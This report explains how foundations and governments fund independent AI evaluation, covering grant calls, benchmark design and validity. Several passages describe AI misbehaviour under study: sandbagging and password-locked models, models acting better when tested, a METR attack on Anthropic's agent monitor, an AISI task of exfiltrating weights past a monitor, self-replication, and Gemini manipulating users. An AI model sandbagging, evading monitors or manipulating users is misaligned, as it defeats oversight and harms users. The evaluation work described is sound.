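# How funders choose independent AI evaluation projects when money, compute and model access are limited

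## Why do funders pay for AI evaluation outside the labs?

Independent AI evaluation is the testing of AI models by university groups, nonprofits, companies or individuals that did not build them. The companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are known as labs, and they also test their own models. Many specialist independent evaluators are nonprofits with little or nothing to sell, so they depend on foundations, governments and private donors. These funders cannot fund every worthwhile project because money, compute and access to models are all limited.

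### From task to score

Evaluators usually give a model a series of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses, as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) explains. Some tests measure what a model can do, for instance in hacking or biology, and others look for bad behaviour, such as lying. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* on capability evaluations, which closed in April 2025, gives the most careful definitions. Open Philanthropy is a large American grantmaker that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. A task is a single problem. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which evaluators reuse to compare models. An evaluation is the whole process of measurement, including the tasks, test conditions, grading and reporting of results.

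Much of the work funders want concerns AI agents. An agent is a model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a command line, so that it can pursue a goal over many steps. A program carries out each action the model chooses and returns the result to the model, which then chooses the next action.

In an earlier call, from 2023, Open Philanthropy gave the example of a test in which researchers asked an agent built on GPT-4 to phish a volunteer, which means tricking the person into giving away login details. The agent researched its target online and wrote a reasonable email, but it built an unconvincing web page. The researchers graded each task as complete, partially complete or incomplete, and they defined "partially complete" for each task in advance. Suppose a benchmark has ten such tasks and gives one point for a complete task and half a point for a partially complete one. An agent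 that completes three tasks and partially completes four scores five out of ten.

To interpret that score, a reader also needs to know which tools the agent had, how many attempts it got, how much compute it used, and what skilled people score on the same tasks. Whoever runs the test chooses the tools, attempts and compute, and each choice can change the score.

### The labs' interest in the result

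Open Philanthropy's first reason for paying outsiders was that labs have incentives to downplay the risks of their models, so relying only on their internal claims, it argued, creates a conflict of interest. It wrote more bluntly in the announcement of the call that, as the stakes rise, "we can't trust AI companies to verify their own claims."

A lab's tests of its own models can be a concern even if nobody cheats. When OpenAI reported that its o3 model had scored 25% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, OpenAI had run the test itself, had used far more computing power than earlier models got, and had access to the benchmark. Open Philanthropy noted all three facts in a footnote. The score may have been sound, but outsiders could not easily tell how much of the gain came from the model and how much from the test conditions.

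The problem is worse when a score has consequences. Several labs have made "if-then commitments", promises to take a costly step, such as pausing training, if a model crosses a stated threshold of ability. A lab that grades its own threshold test is also the one that has to take that step if the model crosses the threshold. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, describe the pressure this puts on a lab's safety staff, who may have to narrow their checks or sign off early to meet a release date.

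Outside evaluators have a conflict of interest when the labs they evaluate pay them. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, give the example of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that ignored signs of fraud at Enron while auditing its books and earning millions from it in consulting fees. The same concern arose in September 2026, when Anthropic hired the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside Anthropic, which is paying for the work directly. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) concedes that there is "no settled system for funding independent evaluation", and the company has said that in the long run the money should come from pooled or government sources. Accenture also has a separate business relationship with Anthropic to promote its tools to companies, as NPR noted. On the day of the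 announcement, more than 100 AI researchers signed a letter asking that embedded evaluators have no other significant commercial business with the labs, according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*.

A foundation grant can make an evaluator more independent of AI companies than a lab contract would, but not completely independent. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents, accepts no funding from AI companies but uses large amounts of free model time that they provide. It has disclosed that this, together with its work on unreleased models, gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them. Critics such as David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, have also questioned METR's ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

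### Research that no company has enough reason to buy

The second reason is economic. In *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI*, the philanthropic science funder Schmidt Sciences calls basic advances in this field a "global public good", meaning that many people can use them at once and their producer cannot easily withhold them from those who have not paid. It notes that labs do most of the safety research on the largest models. It argues that labs often have weaker commercial incentives to do foundational, pre-product research than to improve capabilities, especially when the benefits of that research are spread widely or arrive late.

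A lab that works out why a popular safety test fails to forecast how models behave in real use pays the full cost of that research. Publishing the finding also benefits its rivals, regulators and customers, while keeping it private leaves everyone else's tests no better. Either way, the world gets less of this research than it could use. The gaps that Schmidt Sciences lists fit this account. Many current tests, it says, are brittle, overlap heavily with one another, or are easy to train a model to pass. It wants tests that measure what they claim to measure (construct validity) and whose results forecast behaviour in real use (predictive validity).

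In 2023, Open Philanthropy wanted benchmarks that would bring experts with opposite expectations about AI closer to agreement, so that policymakers would have a scientific consensus to work from. Open Philanthropy did not use the term "public good", but such a consensus resembles one because no customer pays for it.

The public-good case for funding evaluation is weaker where buyers want to know which model does a job best, because companies already pay for some of that work. Snorkel AI (2026), a firm that builds training data for labs and other businesses, has committed $3 million to open benchmarks and related research, and the projects it highlights lean heavily towards coding, office software and professional workflows. Vals AI, a for-profit evaluator that tests models on industry-specific tasks, announced a $40 million funding round in August 2026. Under its 2023 call, Open Philanthropy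 recommended $547,452 to Carnegie Mellon University for a similar kind of benchmark, covering web-based tasks in the work of software engineers, managers and accountants. A funder looking at the same proposal in 2026 would have to ask whether a company would pay for it anyway. The public-good case is much stronger for research on whether tests measure what they are meant to, and for evaluations of dangerous abilities that no customer wants to buy.

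### Who the funders are

Four kinds of funder pay for AI evaluation outside the labs. Foundations, such as Schmidt Sciences and Open Philanthropy, give away private money and choose their own topics. Government institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute, test models themselves and also support outside groups, including METR. Research councils, such as those in UK Research and Innovation, spend public money on university research through competitions that other scientists help to judge. Lab-backed funds pay outsiders with money that comes from or is tied to a lab. For example, Anthropic has offered $5 million, with model access and technical help, for independent evaluations of how AI affects users' wellbeing.

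The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit tied to OpenAI, works on a larger scale. It was finalising more than $130 million in grants for what it calls AI resilience when Zaremba's *Resilience in the age of AI* called for independent institutions to evaluate model safety. Evaluation is one part of that programme, which also covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and young people. Lab-backed money helps with the public-good problem because it pays for research that others can use. It does less to reduce the conflict of interest, because the lab or its affiliate still chooses the topics and the recipients.

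### What runs short

Six resources limit what any of these funders can achieve: cash, compute, model access, experts' time, grant staff's time, and the months before a result goes out of date.

Cash has become easier to find. METR reported in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. Its contributions for the whole of 2024 were $13.6 million, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). The figures are not directly comparable, since donors may pay out a commitment over several years, but they show a clear increase. Evaluators with cash can usually buy compute, meaning machine time and paid calls to a model. Open Philanthropy's 2023 grants included credits for both. A grant that covers model use can also mean that an evaluator doesn't have to rely on a lab for free access.

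Money can secure only some of the expert time that evaluations need. In its 2025 call for proposals, Open Philanthropy asked for tasks hard enough to take world-class specialists days or more. Someone has to write and check each task, and someone else may have to attempt it to set a human baseline, the score that people with stated skills reach. Higher pay attracts some of these people, but the pool is small and the labs hire from it too. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff. In an earlier policy proposal, Anthropic wrote that talent for red-teaming, or attacking a system to expose its flaws, was "almost exclusively within private AI labs."

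Grant staff can become scarcer as budgets grow, because a bigger fund draws more applications. Open Philanthropy asked applicants to start with a form that takes about an hour, and warned that most would get no feedback because its capacity was limited. It can hire more staff, but those who can tell a good evaluation proposal from a merely plausible one could often be running evaluations themselves.

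Money helps least with model access. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that most outside tests of frontier models use an application programming interface (API), the channel that software uses to send a model requests. Deeper access and testing before release both require the lab's consent, and the lab also sets the schedule for pre-release tests. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological abilities, got four business days with OpenAI's Astra model before its release, although an independent evaluation often needs at least 20, according to a standard that several evaluators have adopted. With more money, SecureBio could have assigned more people to the test, but it could not have bought more time. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and that only legal mandates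 would change this.

Evaluations also go out of date, and a benchmark can easily take longer to build than models take to catch up with it. The best models scored under 2% on FrontierMath when it came out, and o3 had reached 25% by the time Open Philanthropy wrote its 2025 call. Grants from Open Philanthropy's 2023 call were meant to run for six months to two years, and Schmidt Sciences offers one to three years. Findings about a particular system may go out of date even faster. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit can become misleading within days or weeks, because labs keep changing their models and the software around them. Funders can reduce the problem somewhat by paying for repeat tests and harder tasks. They can also favour questions whose answers will outlast the current models, and Schmidt Sciences lists resistance to obsolescence among its goals.

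### The case for leaving it to the labs

These obstacles raise the question of whether labs should do the testing themselves. Labs know how they trained their models, can examine versions that no outsider sees, and need no contract to start testing. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that outside evaluators typically get limited access, information and time. Giving them more can strain a lab's staff, and Charnock and colleagues add that hosting evaluators may slow or displace other work on both sides. Anthropic took part in two large outside test suites, BIG-bench and Stanford's HELM, and reported that both had brought new difficulties, even though third-party evaluation seems useful in principle.

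Labs can evaluate their own models more cheaply than outsiders can. A test that a lab's engineer can run in an afternoon may take an outsider weeks of negotiation, though standard contracts and a designated contact at the lab would save some of that time.

Brundage and colleagues accept that labs have better access, but argue that labs' statements lack the credibility of a disinterested party's and that labs have a limited ability to foresee the outside risks of what they build. Two cases support the second point, because outsiders found problems that the labs had missed despite their better access. In March 2026 a single METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several weaknesses that Anthropic had not known about. The nonprofit FAR.AI found that Google's Gemini would manipulate users into endorsing mass violence,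 though it refused the same request when someone made it directly. Google then built its own manipulation tests and cut Gemini's compliance on those topics by more than 50 percentage points, according to Founders Pledge, a donor organisation that was describing its own $500,000 grant to FAR.AI and so had a reason to present the results favourably.

A more radical objection is that better measurement changes nothing, whoever does it. A commenter on Open Philanthropy's 2025 announcement called the labs' safety frameworks "safety-washing" and said no one could base a decision on benchmarks like Cybench, which tests hacking, or RE-Bench, which tests AI research skills. Open Philanthropy replied that labs are not the main audience for the results and that voluntary frameworks should not govern release decisions in the long term. It defended the two benchmarks as useful but imperfect proxies, and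 conceded that such tests would have to become harder and more robust before anyone could rely on them.

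## Which evaluation questions do foundations fund?

Foundations have mostly funded tests of what AI agents can do. In 2025 the largest of these funders, Open Philanthropy, limited its call for new benchmarks to abilities that could contribute to a catastrophe. Foundations also fund research on whether a test score means what readers take it to mean, and whether it still does after labs have trained models to do well on the test. Two calls from Open Philanthropy and a research agenda from Schmidt Sciences set out these questions in detail.

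### The 2023 call: can agents do consequential work?

In 2023, Open Philanthropy hoped to narrow a disagreement among experts about large language models (LLMs), the text-generating systems behind products such as ChatGPT. Some experts expected agents built from LLMs to outperform professionals at almost everything within five to twenty years, while others expected modest effects in a few sectors. Cotra (2023) announced two calls for research on the question. The larger call funded agent benchmarks, and Open Philanthropy expected to give each project between $0.3 million and $3 million. It closed the call in July 2024 after funding $25 million in grants.

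Existing tests did little to help settle the dispute. Most consisted of self-contained questions for a chatbot. The few tests of agents used games or small errands, such as finding a fact on a website, and even a perfect score on all of them would not show how close an agent was to doing a job. Open Philanthropy therefore asked above all for three properties, which it called the "three Cs": construct validity, consequential tasks and a continuous scale.

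Open Philanthropy explained construct validity with an example from psychology. An interviewer who wants to measure well-being might ask people how satisfied they are with their lives, but some unhappy people will give a cheerful answer because it is more respectable, so their scores will overstate their well-being. For agents, Open Philanthropy wanted to measure their likely effect on the world in the near future, so it favoured tasks from real professions in realistic settings. It held games to a higher standard because nobody knows how to convert a chess rating into an economic effect, and sceptics and enthusiasts would draw different conclusions from the same rating.

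A consequential task is one that would matter a great deal if an agent could do it. The most extreme example in the call was a proposal by DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman to tell an AI system to go and make a million dollars. The actual threshold was lower. A benchmark's hardest tasks should take a typical expert in a fairly common and well-paid profession at least a few hours, and the rest could be much shorter.

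The continuous scale was meant to give early warning. Scores on several benchmarks had jumped from below 10% to above 50% in a short time, which can happen when an agent must get every step of a task right. An agent that succeeds at each of ten steps 70% of the time completes 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%, of its attempts. At 95% per step, it completes about 60%. A pass-or-fail score stays close to zero through most of that improvement and then rises sharply, whereas a score for each step would have risen from 70% to 95%. Besides partial credit, Open Philanthropy suggested asking experts to rate how close an agent came, counting how often a human had to help, and including tasks with no obvious ceiling, such as making a small machine-learning model more accurate. It admitted that it did not know how to guarantee smooth progress in practice.

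In return, Open Philanthropy was willing to give up properties that benchmark designers usually value. A single task could take hours and cost hundreds or thousands of dollars to run, and humans could do the grading. Two runs of the same agent could end differently, because tasks that involve dealing with people rarely go the same way twice. A benchmark could have only ten or twenty tasks, whereas WebArena, a well-known test of web errands, has 812. Open Philanthropy expected the properties it gave up to fundamentally conflict with the three Cs. Tasks that are cheap to run, exactly repeatable and gradable by a script tend to be small and artificial, and few research groups could write hundreds of tasks that each resemble an afternoon of professional work.

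Small benchmarks give imprecise scores. If an agent passes half of 20 independent tasks, the 95% margin of error on its score is about 22 percentage points, compared with about 3 points for 812 tasks. A 20-task benchmark therefore cannot separate two similar models. This imprecision does little harm when the question is whether agents can do hard professional work at all, but more when a lab has promised to pause training at a stated score.

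### What the 2023 call left out

Open Philanthropy's call excluded much of what people usually mean by testing AI. It ruled out benchmarks that only check a model's text answers, new agent designs, and projects that apply AI to good causes, as well as three kinds of study that bear more directly on safety and social effects.

Open Philanthropy wanted benchmarks to measure agents' skill separately from their resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. Some researchers had replied that resistance is part of competence, since few companies will buy an agent that strangers can hijack. Open Philanthropy found this plausible but still wanted to know how competent agents are when they don't refuse. That was a sensible choice for a benchmark, because otherwise a low score could reflect either inability or refusal. Open Philanthropy was still interested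 in jailbreaks, and its later call for technical safety research marked them as one of its favourites among 21 topics (Open Philanthropy, 2025).

It also excluded tests of models' values, ethics and fairness, without giving a separate reason. Finally, it excluded broader studies of real-world impact, including randomised trials, and left these to a smaller companion call, Open Philanthropy's *Studying and Forecasting the Real-World Impacts of Systems Built from LLMs*. That call's examples include a GitHub study in which programmers with an AI assistant wrote a simple web server in about one hour instead of two. Opinion polls, interviews with companies and expert forecasts were also eligible. Open Philanthropy most wanted forecasts of what would happen in the world if models reached a given benchmark score.

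The companion call closed in May 2024 after $2 million in grants, less than a tenth of what the benchmark call paid out. Open Philanthropy had warned that it would reject more of these proposals, because it expected them to vary more in how well they served its priorities. The imbalance weakened the programme, because it takes studies of real work to test whether benchmark tasks resemble it. Ajeya Cotra, who drafted most of both calls, later discussed a randomised trial by METR on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. Software developers in the trial had worked more slowly with AI tools than without them. Cotra did not expect that result to last, but she was glad that researchers had started to check benchmark scores against speed in real work.

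### The 2025 call: from ruling out to ruling in

By February 2025 models had begun to pass the existing tests. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched or beat human experts in two of the five categories of LAB-Bench, a benchmark of biology research skills. Open Philanthropy opened a second call, with grants of $200,000 to $5 million. This time it accepted benchmarks only if they measured abilities relevant to global catastrophic risk, which it defined as a risk of harm on an enormous scale, such as a threat to billions of lives.

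New tests were needed because many existing tests of dangerous abilities measure prerequisites, which makes them better at ruling a risk out than ruling it in. A model that cannot read a scientific figure or plan a simple experiment is unlikely to guide someone through making a pathogen, so a low score helps rule out that risk. A high score is much weaker evidence of danger, because a model can have the prerequisites and still lack the dangerous ability. Open Philanthropy gave LAB-Bench and Cybench as examples. LAB-Bench covers skills such as designing protocols but does not directly test whether a model can help with a biology project from start to finish. Cybench does not test whether an agent can find the rare, previously unknown software flaws that elite hackers use.

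In a hypothetical example, a new model has a 20% chance of being dangerous. If 95% of dangerous models and 60% of harmless ones pass an easy test, a pass raises that chance to only about 28%, and a failure lowers it to 3%. If 70% of dangerous models and 2% of harmless ones pass a much harder test, a pass raises the chance to about 90%, and a failure lowers it to 7%. Passing the harder test is therefore much stronger evidence of danger, while failing it is slightly weaker evidence of safety.

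Once most new models pass an easy test for dangerous capabilities, the test can no longer reassure anyone. Unless its makers replace it, labs and governments learn only that a model might be dangerous, which they already knew. Open Philanthropy thought that confirming a risk would probably also require trying to get the best possible performance from a model, testing it after release, and working closely with specialists in the field. It warned that even these steps might not be enough.

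Four kinds of ability had priority:

- AI research and development, meaning the work of top AI researchers and engineers. A model that could do it might speed up AI progress beyond society's ability to adapt.
- Rapid mastery of unfamiliar, hostile environments, such as a new competitive game, a cyberattack in progress or a contest for real resources. Open Philanthropy considered this central to scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system.
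- Abilities that could undermine human oversight. These include scheming, persuasion and situational awareness, which is a model's knowledge of what it is and of the circumstances it is in.
- Offensive hacking across the whole "kill chain", the sequence of stages from first reconnaissance to final damage. Scores should relate to what specific kinds of attacker can do.

Biology is not among the four, even though LAB-Bench was one of the call's main examples of an ageing test. This may be partly because Open Philanthropy treated AI research skill, the first of the four, as an early indicator for biology, chemistry and weapons development. It expected models to become good at AI research before other sciences, because experiments on software give quick feedback and need little physical work. Applicants could also propose a benchmark for any other ability if they described a specific way it could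 lead to catastrophe.

The technical criteria had changed as well. Construct validity was still a criterion, but it now meant that tasks should match the hardest steps in a catastrophic scenario, which agents would have to find and link together without help. The continuous scale, one of the three Cs in 2023, became optional. Good scientific practice was now required, so designers had to keep some test questions private, compare scores on the private and public questions, and document the prompts and software around the model. Open Philanthropy still accepted messy tasks, since a researcher can fully document a test that never runs the same way twice. Documentation mattered because the results would now have to persuade governments and labs to take costly action, and they could easily dismiss undocumented results.

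### Research on evaluation itself

The 2025 call also covered outsiders' access to models and what Open Philanthropy called the science of evaluations. For the latter, it dropped the restriction to catastrophic risk, provided the findings could carry over to dangerous abilities.

Some of Open Philanthropy's questions were about scaling, which is how ability grows as developers add resources. A larger model with more training usually scores higher, but the same model can also score higher with better tools, better instructions or some extra training. *Measuring the impact of post-training enhancements*, a study on Open Philanthropy's reading list, found that fine-tuning, or further training on selected examples, raised GPT-4's results by 26 percentage points, while changes to the agent software around it made no statistically significant difference. With OpenAI's o1-preview, however, METR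 got much better results after changing the agent software. A model that scores below a threshold in January may therefore cross it in June even if the lab has not trained a new model. Open Philanthropy wanted research on how large these gains are and which advances should trigger a new test.

Open Philanthropy also asked how abilities relate to one another. A realistic hacking exercise may take weeks, while a coding quiz takes minutes. If quiz scores predict exercise results, evaluators can run the quiz on every model and save the exercise for models that come close to a worrying level. *Observational Scaling Laws*, another study on the list, gave some evidence that such predictions are possible. It found that three underlying components summarise models' abilities, and that each component rises by a fixed amount with every tenfold increase in training compute. This pattern may not hold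 for future models, a risk Open Philanthropy listed among its open questions.

A third group of questions was about misleading results. A score can be too high because the test questions were in the model's training data, which is called contamination. One remedy is to write new questions of the same type and difficulty, as researchers did with GSM1k, a new version of a popular school mathematics test. A score can also be too low because the tester doesn't know how to get the model to perform at its best, or because the model is sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming. Open Philanthropy asked how easily a developer could train a model to do badly on one dangerous-capability test without anyone noticing.

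Researchers can study deliberate underperformance with "password-locked" models, which are trained to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password. They then try to recover the ability without the password. Because they know what the model can do, they can measure how much each method recovers. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* found that fine-tuning recovers hidden abilities efficiently. This is reassuring, but only for evaluators whom the lab allows to fine-tune its model, and ordinary access does not always include fine-tuning.

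A week before the application deadline, an Open Philanthropy staff member wrote in *Evals projects I’d like to see, and a call to apply* that many strong benchmark proposals had come in, but that there were still easy opportunities in evaluation science and in access for outsiders. The staff member described current practice as closer to "model whispering" than to science. Academic incentives may partly explain why applicants favored benchmarks. Researchers who build a benchmark are cited each time a lab reports a score on it, while those who study how prompts distort other people's benchmarks get less credit.

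This research could also help labs build stronger models. A commenter on *Evals projects I'd like to see, and a call to apply* worried that measuring the gains from post-training methods would show labs which methods to pursue, and suggested studying an old model instead. The post's author liked the idea but replied that researchers need frontier models to measure the current upper limit of performance, and doubted that researchers outside the labs would speed up progress much. Open Philanthropy addressed the same objection in 2023, accepting that benchmarks might accelerate dangerous AI but judging the benefits to be larger. The author's reply is fairly convincing for outside academics, who have far less compute than labs, but less so for benchmarks, because labs can use a good set of hard tasks as a training target no matter who wrote it.

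### Schmidt Sciences and tests that labs can train against

That last danger is one of the main concerns in Schmidt Sciences' *The Science of Trustworthy AI* (2026). Open Philanthropy's benchmark calls were about what models can do, while Schmidt Sciences is more interested in what they will do, particularly under pressure or in conditions unlike their training. These tendencies are harder to measure than skills because a tester can't just set a task and see whether the model completes it. Schmidt Sciences asks for evaluations with three qualities.

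The first is construct validity, as in Open Philanthropy's calls, but here it applies to hidden properties such as honesty. Suppose a researcher measures honesty by counting false answers to trivia questions. A model that recalls more facts will look more honest, although it may lie just as readily when given a reason to. A more valid test would first establish which questions the model can answer correctly and then give it a reason to answer them falsely.

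Predictive validity, the second quality, is how well test scores predict performance in real use. Suppose a hospital tests ten models on written case histories. The test has predictive validity if the models that score higher also make fewer mistakes with real patients. An excellent test of medical knowledge could still lack it, for instance because real patients leave out symptoms that a written case would include. Checking this requires following the models into use and comparing their results there with their test scores. Schmidt Sciences names healthcare, education and scientific research as places to do this. These studies are slow and depend on data from real use, which labs and their customers control.

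Finally, Schmidt Sciences wants "strategy-proof" evaluations, which stay valid even when a developer or a model tries to do well on them. For example, if a lab trains a model on questions like those in a public safety test, the model's score might rise from 60% to 95%, but only from 60% to 65% on new questions that test the same behaviour. Only 5 of the 35 points gained on the public test would then reflect a real change, and the other 30 would come from training on similar questions. Keeping the questions private reduces this problem but does not remove it, because a lab can also learn from the general style of a test. Schmidt Sciences also asks when developers have reason to reveal abilities that the evaluator does not know about.

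Schmidt Sciences asks how measurement can remain informative when a model recognises a test and behaves better than usual. It also wants estimates of failures too rare to turn up in testing. If a model passes 10,000 independent trials without a failure, evaluators can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. A model used ten million times a day could still fail up to about 3,000 times daily.

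Schmidt Sciences already supports similar projects. BenchCraft is a toolkit that applies measurement theory to benchmark design. Two projects study contamination, and another tests whether reasoning models show the Hawthorne effect, the tendency of people to change their behaviour when someone is watching. In its 2026 call, Schmidt Sciences offered up to $1 million for smaller projects and $1 million to $5 million or more for larger ones. It told applicants that a benchmark without a credible argument for its validity would not be competitive. A proposal that offered only a set of hard tasks would have had a better chance with Open Philanthropy in 2023.

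### Small grants for comparable results

A well-designed test is less useful if nobody can compare its results. Suppose a model solves a type of problem on 30% of its attempts. A tester who allows one attempt reports 30%. Another, who allows five and counts a success if any attempt works, reports 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. Both numbers are correct, although they seem to contradict each other.

Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) describes a $63,000 grant to the EvalEval Coalition, a group of about 400 members that Hugging Face, the University of Edinburgh and the research group EleutherAI jointly host. The coalition had already built a standard format for recording evaluation results, which CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, had adopted. The grant pays for Eval Cards, a public dashboard where researchers and policymakers can read and compare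 results from different labs.

The sum is less than 2% of what Open Philanthropy gave for a single cybersecurity benchmark in 2025. It could be so small because the standard and the membership already existed, leaving only the dashboard to fund. Such infrastructure also serves every type of test, including those that larger funders exclude. However, its value depends on testers filling in the details, and a card can be complete even if the test it describes is poor. Open Philanthropy had asked for similar work in 2025, including guidance on reporting and help moving good tests to Inspect, a free software framework from the UK AI Security Institute.

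### Grants since April 2025

The grants from Open Philanthropy's second call closely matched what the call asked for. In June 2025, Open Philanthropy recommended $3.39 million over three years to the University of California, Berkeley, for a benchmark of cyberattacks across the full kill chain, led by Professor Dawn Song, according to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Cyberoffense Benchmark*. Good Ventures is the foundation Open Philanthropy works with most closely. A second grant, in the call's science strand, gives Professor Tatsunori Hashimoto's group $1.92 million over two years to develop ways of measuring ability that are less affected by factors such as style, according to Good Ventures' *Stanford University — Robust AI benchmarks*. For example, a judge who prefers long, polished answers may mistake good presentation for skill.

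The broader 2023 call had already funded work on two of the 2025 priorities. Good Ventures' *Stanford University — LLM Cybersecurity Benchmark* records $2.94 million in July 2024 for a benchmark of agents' hacking ability. Open Philanthropy also gave $863,143 to a Princeton project on AI research skills under Arvind Narayanan. He is a prominent sceptic of claims about AI, so the grant suited the aim of producing tests that both sides would accept. The main effect of the narrower 2025 call was to exclude projects on more ordinary tasks, such as Carnegie Mellon's benchmark of office work on the web.

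After April 2025, Open Philanthropy sent people with evaluation proposals to its general call on AI governance. That call closed in January 2026. Open Philanthropy, by then renamed Coefficient Giving, said it would put more staff time into finding important gaps itself and less into that call. This lets staff move faster and commission work that nobody has proposed. But outsiders can no longer read a detailed public list of the evaluation questions that the largest funder wants answered.

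Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that its commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, and were on course to exceed $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million. The publication does not say how much of this pays for evaluation. Some of the money in the wider field supports whole evaluation organisations and is not tied to a call for particular questions. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) describes an earlier case, in which a philanthropic collaborative backed METR and the research institute RAND.

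The best available estimate of evaluation's share of funding is old. *Brief analysis of OP technical AI safety funding* counted $28 million of Open Philanthropy grants for technical AI safety in 2024, a narrower category than Coefficient Giving's own total, and found that 68%, or about $19 million, went to evaluations and benchmarks. Excluding evaluations, spending in this category had fallen by about 80% since 2022, and the analysis criticized how few grants went directly to making AI systems safe. The criticism was partly fair at the time, since tests can reveal a danger but cannot remove it. Open Philanthropy partly addressed it the following year with a call for technical safety research in 21 areas.

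Other funders mostly support the same kinds of question on a smaller scale. Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, directed more than $50 million in 2025 to reducing catastrophic risks. The recipients included groups that evaluate AI capabilities and AI's potential to speed up biological misuse, according to Longview Philanthropy's *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF*. The *AI safety funder bulletin* forecasts that Longview's AI safety giving will reach $350 million in 2026, though this also covers much more than evaluation. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 projects that share more than $5 million from a lab-backed fund. The projects include tools for detecting scheming by AI agents and benchmarks for AI-designed experiments.

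Founders Pledge directed roughly $1.2 million in the first half of 2026, of which about $763,000 went to evaluation. Most of the evaluation money was for tests of manipulation, which fewer funders support. It gave $500,000 to FAR.AI and $200,000 to Apart Research for a six-month task force to produce measurements for the EU AI Office. Founders Pledge argued that Google was the only major lab whose published safety framework tracked manipulation as a formal capability, and that the EU regulator had a duty to enforce standards on manipulation but lacked the capacity.

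### The case for testing everyday harms

Most of these agendas leave out harms that AI systems may already cause, such as biased decisions about jobs or loans, leaks of personal data, false information and bad medical or legal advice. Open Philanthropy explicitly excluded fairness tests in 2023, and its governance call excluded work without major relevance to global catastrophic risk. By contrast, the AI Alliance, a coalition that IBM and Meta founded, invites proposals for evaluating political and regional bias, defamation, misinformation and the memorising of personal data, as well as weapons and terrorism. Its *Trusted evals request for proposals* also covers how well models represent people from different countries.

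Critics of the narrower agendas can argue from the funders' own principles. Construct validity favours realistic tasks, and most real use of AI is ordinary advice, writing and office work. The researcher Vera Liao, whom Open Philanthropy cited in 2023, argued that evaluation should start from how people will use models in practice. Tests for everyday harms are also easier to validate, because researchers can compare a bias score with thousands of real decisions but have no similar record of catastrophes. The choice of priorities also depends on contested forecasts. In the same 2023 survey, according to Open Philanthropy, AI experts gave even odds of automating all tasks by 2048 but all occupations only by 2120.

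The funders favor tests for catastrophic risks mainly because of the scale of the possible harm. A small chance of harm to billions of people can outweigh a near-certain harm to thousands, and money for testing may also do more good before a disaster than after it. Open Philanthropy saw the experts' disagreement as a reason to pay for tests, which is a good answer to the objection that the risks are speculative. But this shows only that Open Philanthropy expects to do more good by funding these tests, not that tests of everyday harms are a poor use of money.

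The omission would matter less if other foundations paid for such tests, but Humanity AI, a collaboration of ten foundations, focuses on AI's effects on workers, the press and civil rights. Its first grantees work in those fields and in libraries and foreign policy, and none is a benchmark lab, according to Granted AI, which publishes advice for grant applicants. Foundations concerned with catastrophic risk may therefore consider a university group's plan to test models for bias in hiring outside their scope, while those concerned with social effects may find it too technical. AI companies fill part of the gap, but they choose the topics, as Anthropic did with its fund for studies of users' wellbeing.

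The two agendas overlap in places. Open Philanthropy lists persuasion because a model could talk people out of supervising it. The same ability could help a chatbot mislead a voter or a lonely teenager. Schmidt Sciences asks how extended conversations can lead models to manipulate users or seek their approval, and its existing projects include work on misinformation and privacy. Better methods for detecting contamination or estimating rare failures would improve tests of biased hiring as much as tests of hacking. Someone would still have to pay for the hiring test itself, including realistic job applications, specialists to check the results, and data on what employers did with the model's advice.

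## Which evaluation questions do governments fund?

Governments mostly pay outside researchers to study how AI behaves in places such as hospitals and phone networks, and how developers could keep advanced systems under control. Governments usually measure AI's dangerous abilities themselves or hire a contractor to do it. This division is clearest in the UK, where the AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), both tests frontier models and gives grants. The institute opened in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and took its present name in February 2025.

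### What the UK institute keeps for itself

The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* divides the institute's research into risk research, which measures what models can do and how that could cause harm, and solutions research, which looks for ways to prevent the harm. The institute places its grants and its published lists of open problems under solutions. It relies mainly on its own staff and government partners for risk research.

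When the agenda came out in 2025, those staff had already built more than 80 automated tests of hacking skill and 50 tasks on whether an agent could copy itself across the internet. For the self-replication tasks, they split the process into smaller abilities and wrote tests for each. In one task, an agent has to smuggle out a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) while finishing a legitimate job, without alerting a second model that is monitoring it. Automated tests often fail to show the most a model can do, so the institute also has teams of cybersecurity and AI specialists work with models by hand.

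Governments have good reasons to keep such work in-house. The institute plans its cyber tests with the National Cyber Security Centre, which is unlikely to share everything it knows about attackers with a university. The institute also tests models before release, on schedules that would not suit a two-year grant. It leaves its work on "dual-use science", which covers biology and chemistry, out of the agenda, and says its methods are too sensitive to publish in full. That is understandable, but it means outsiders cannot check some of the most important tests.

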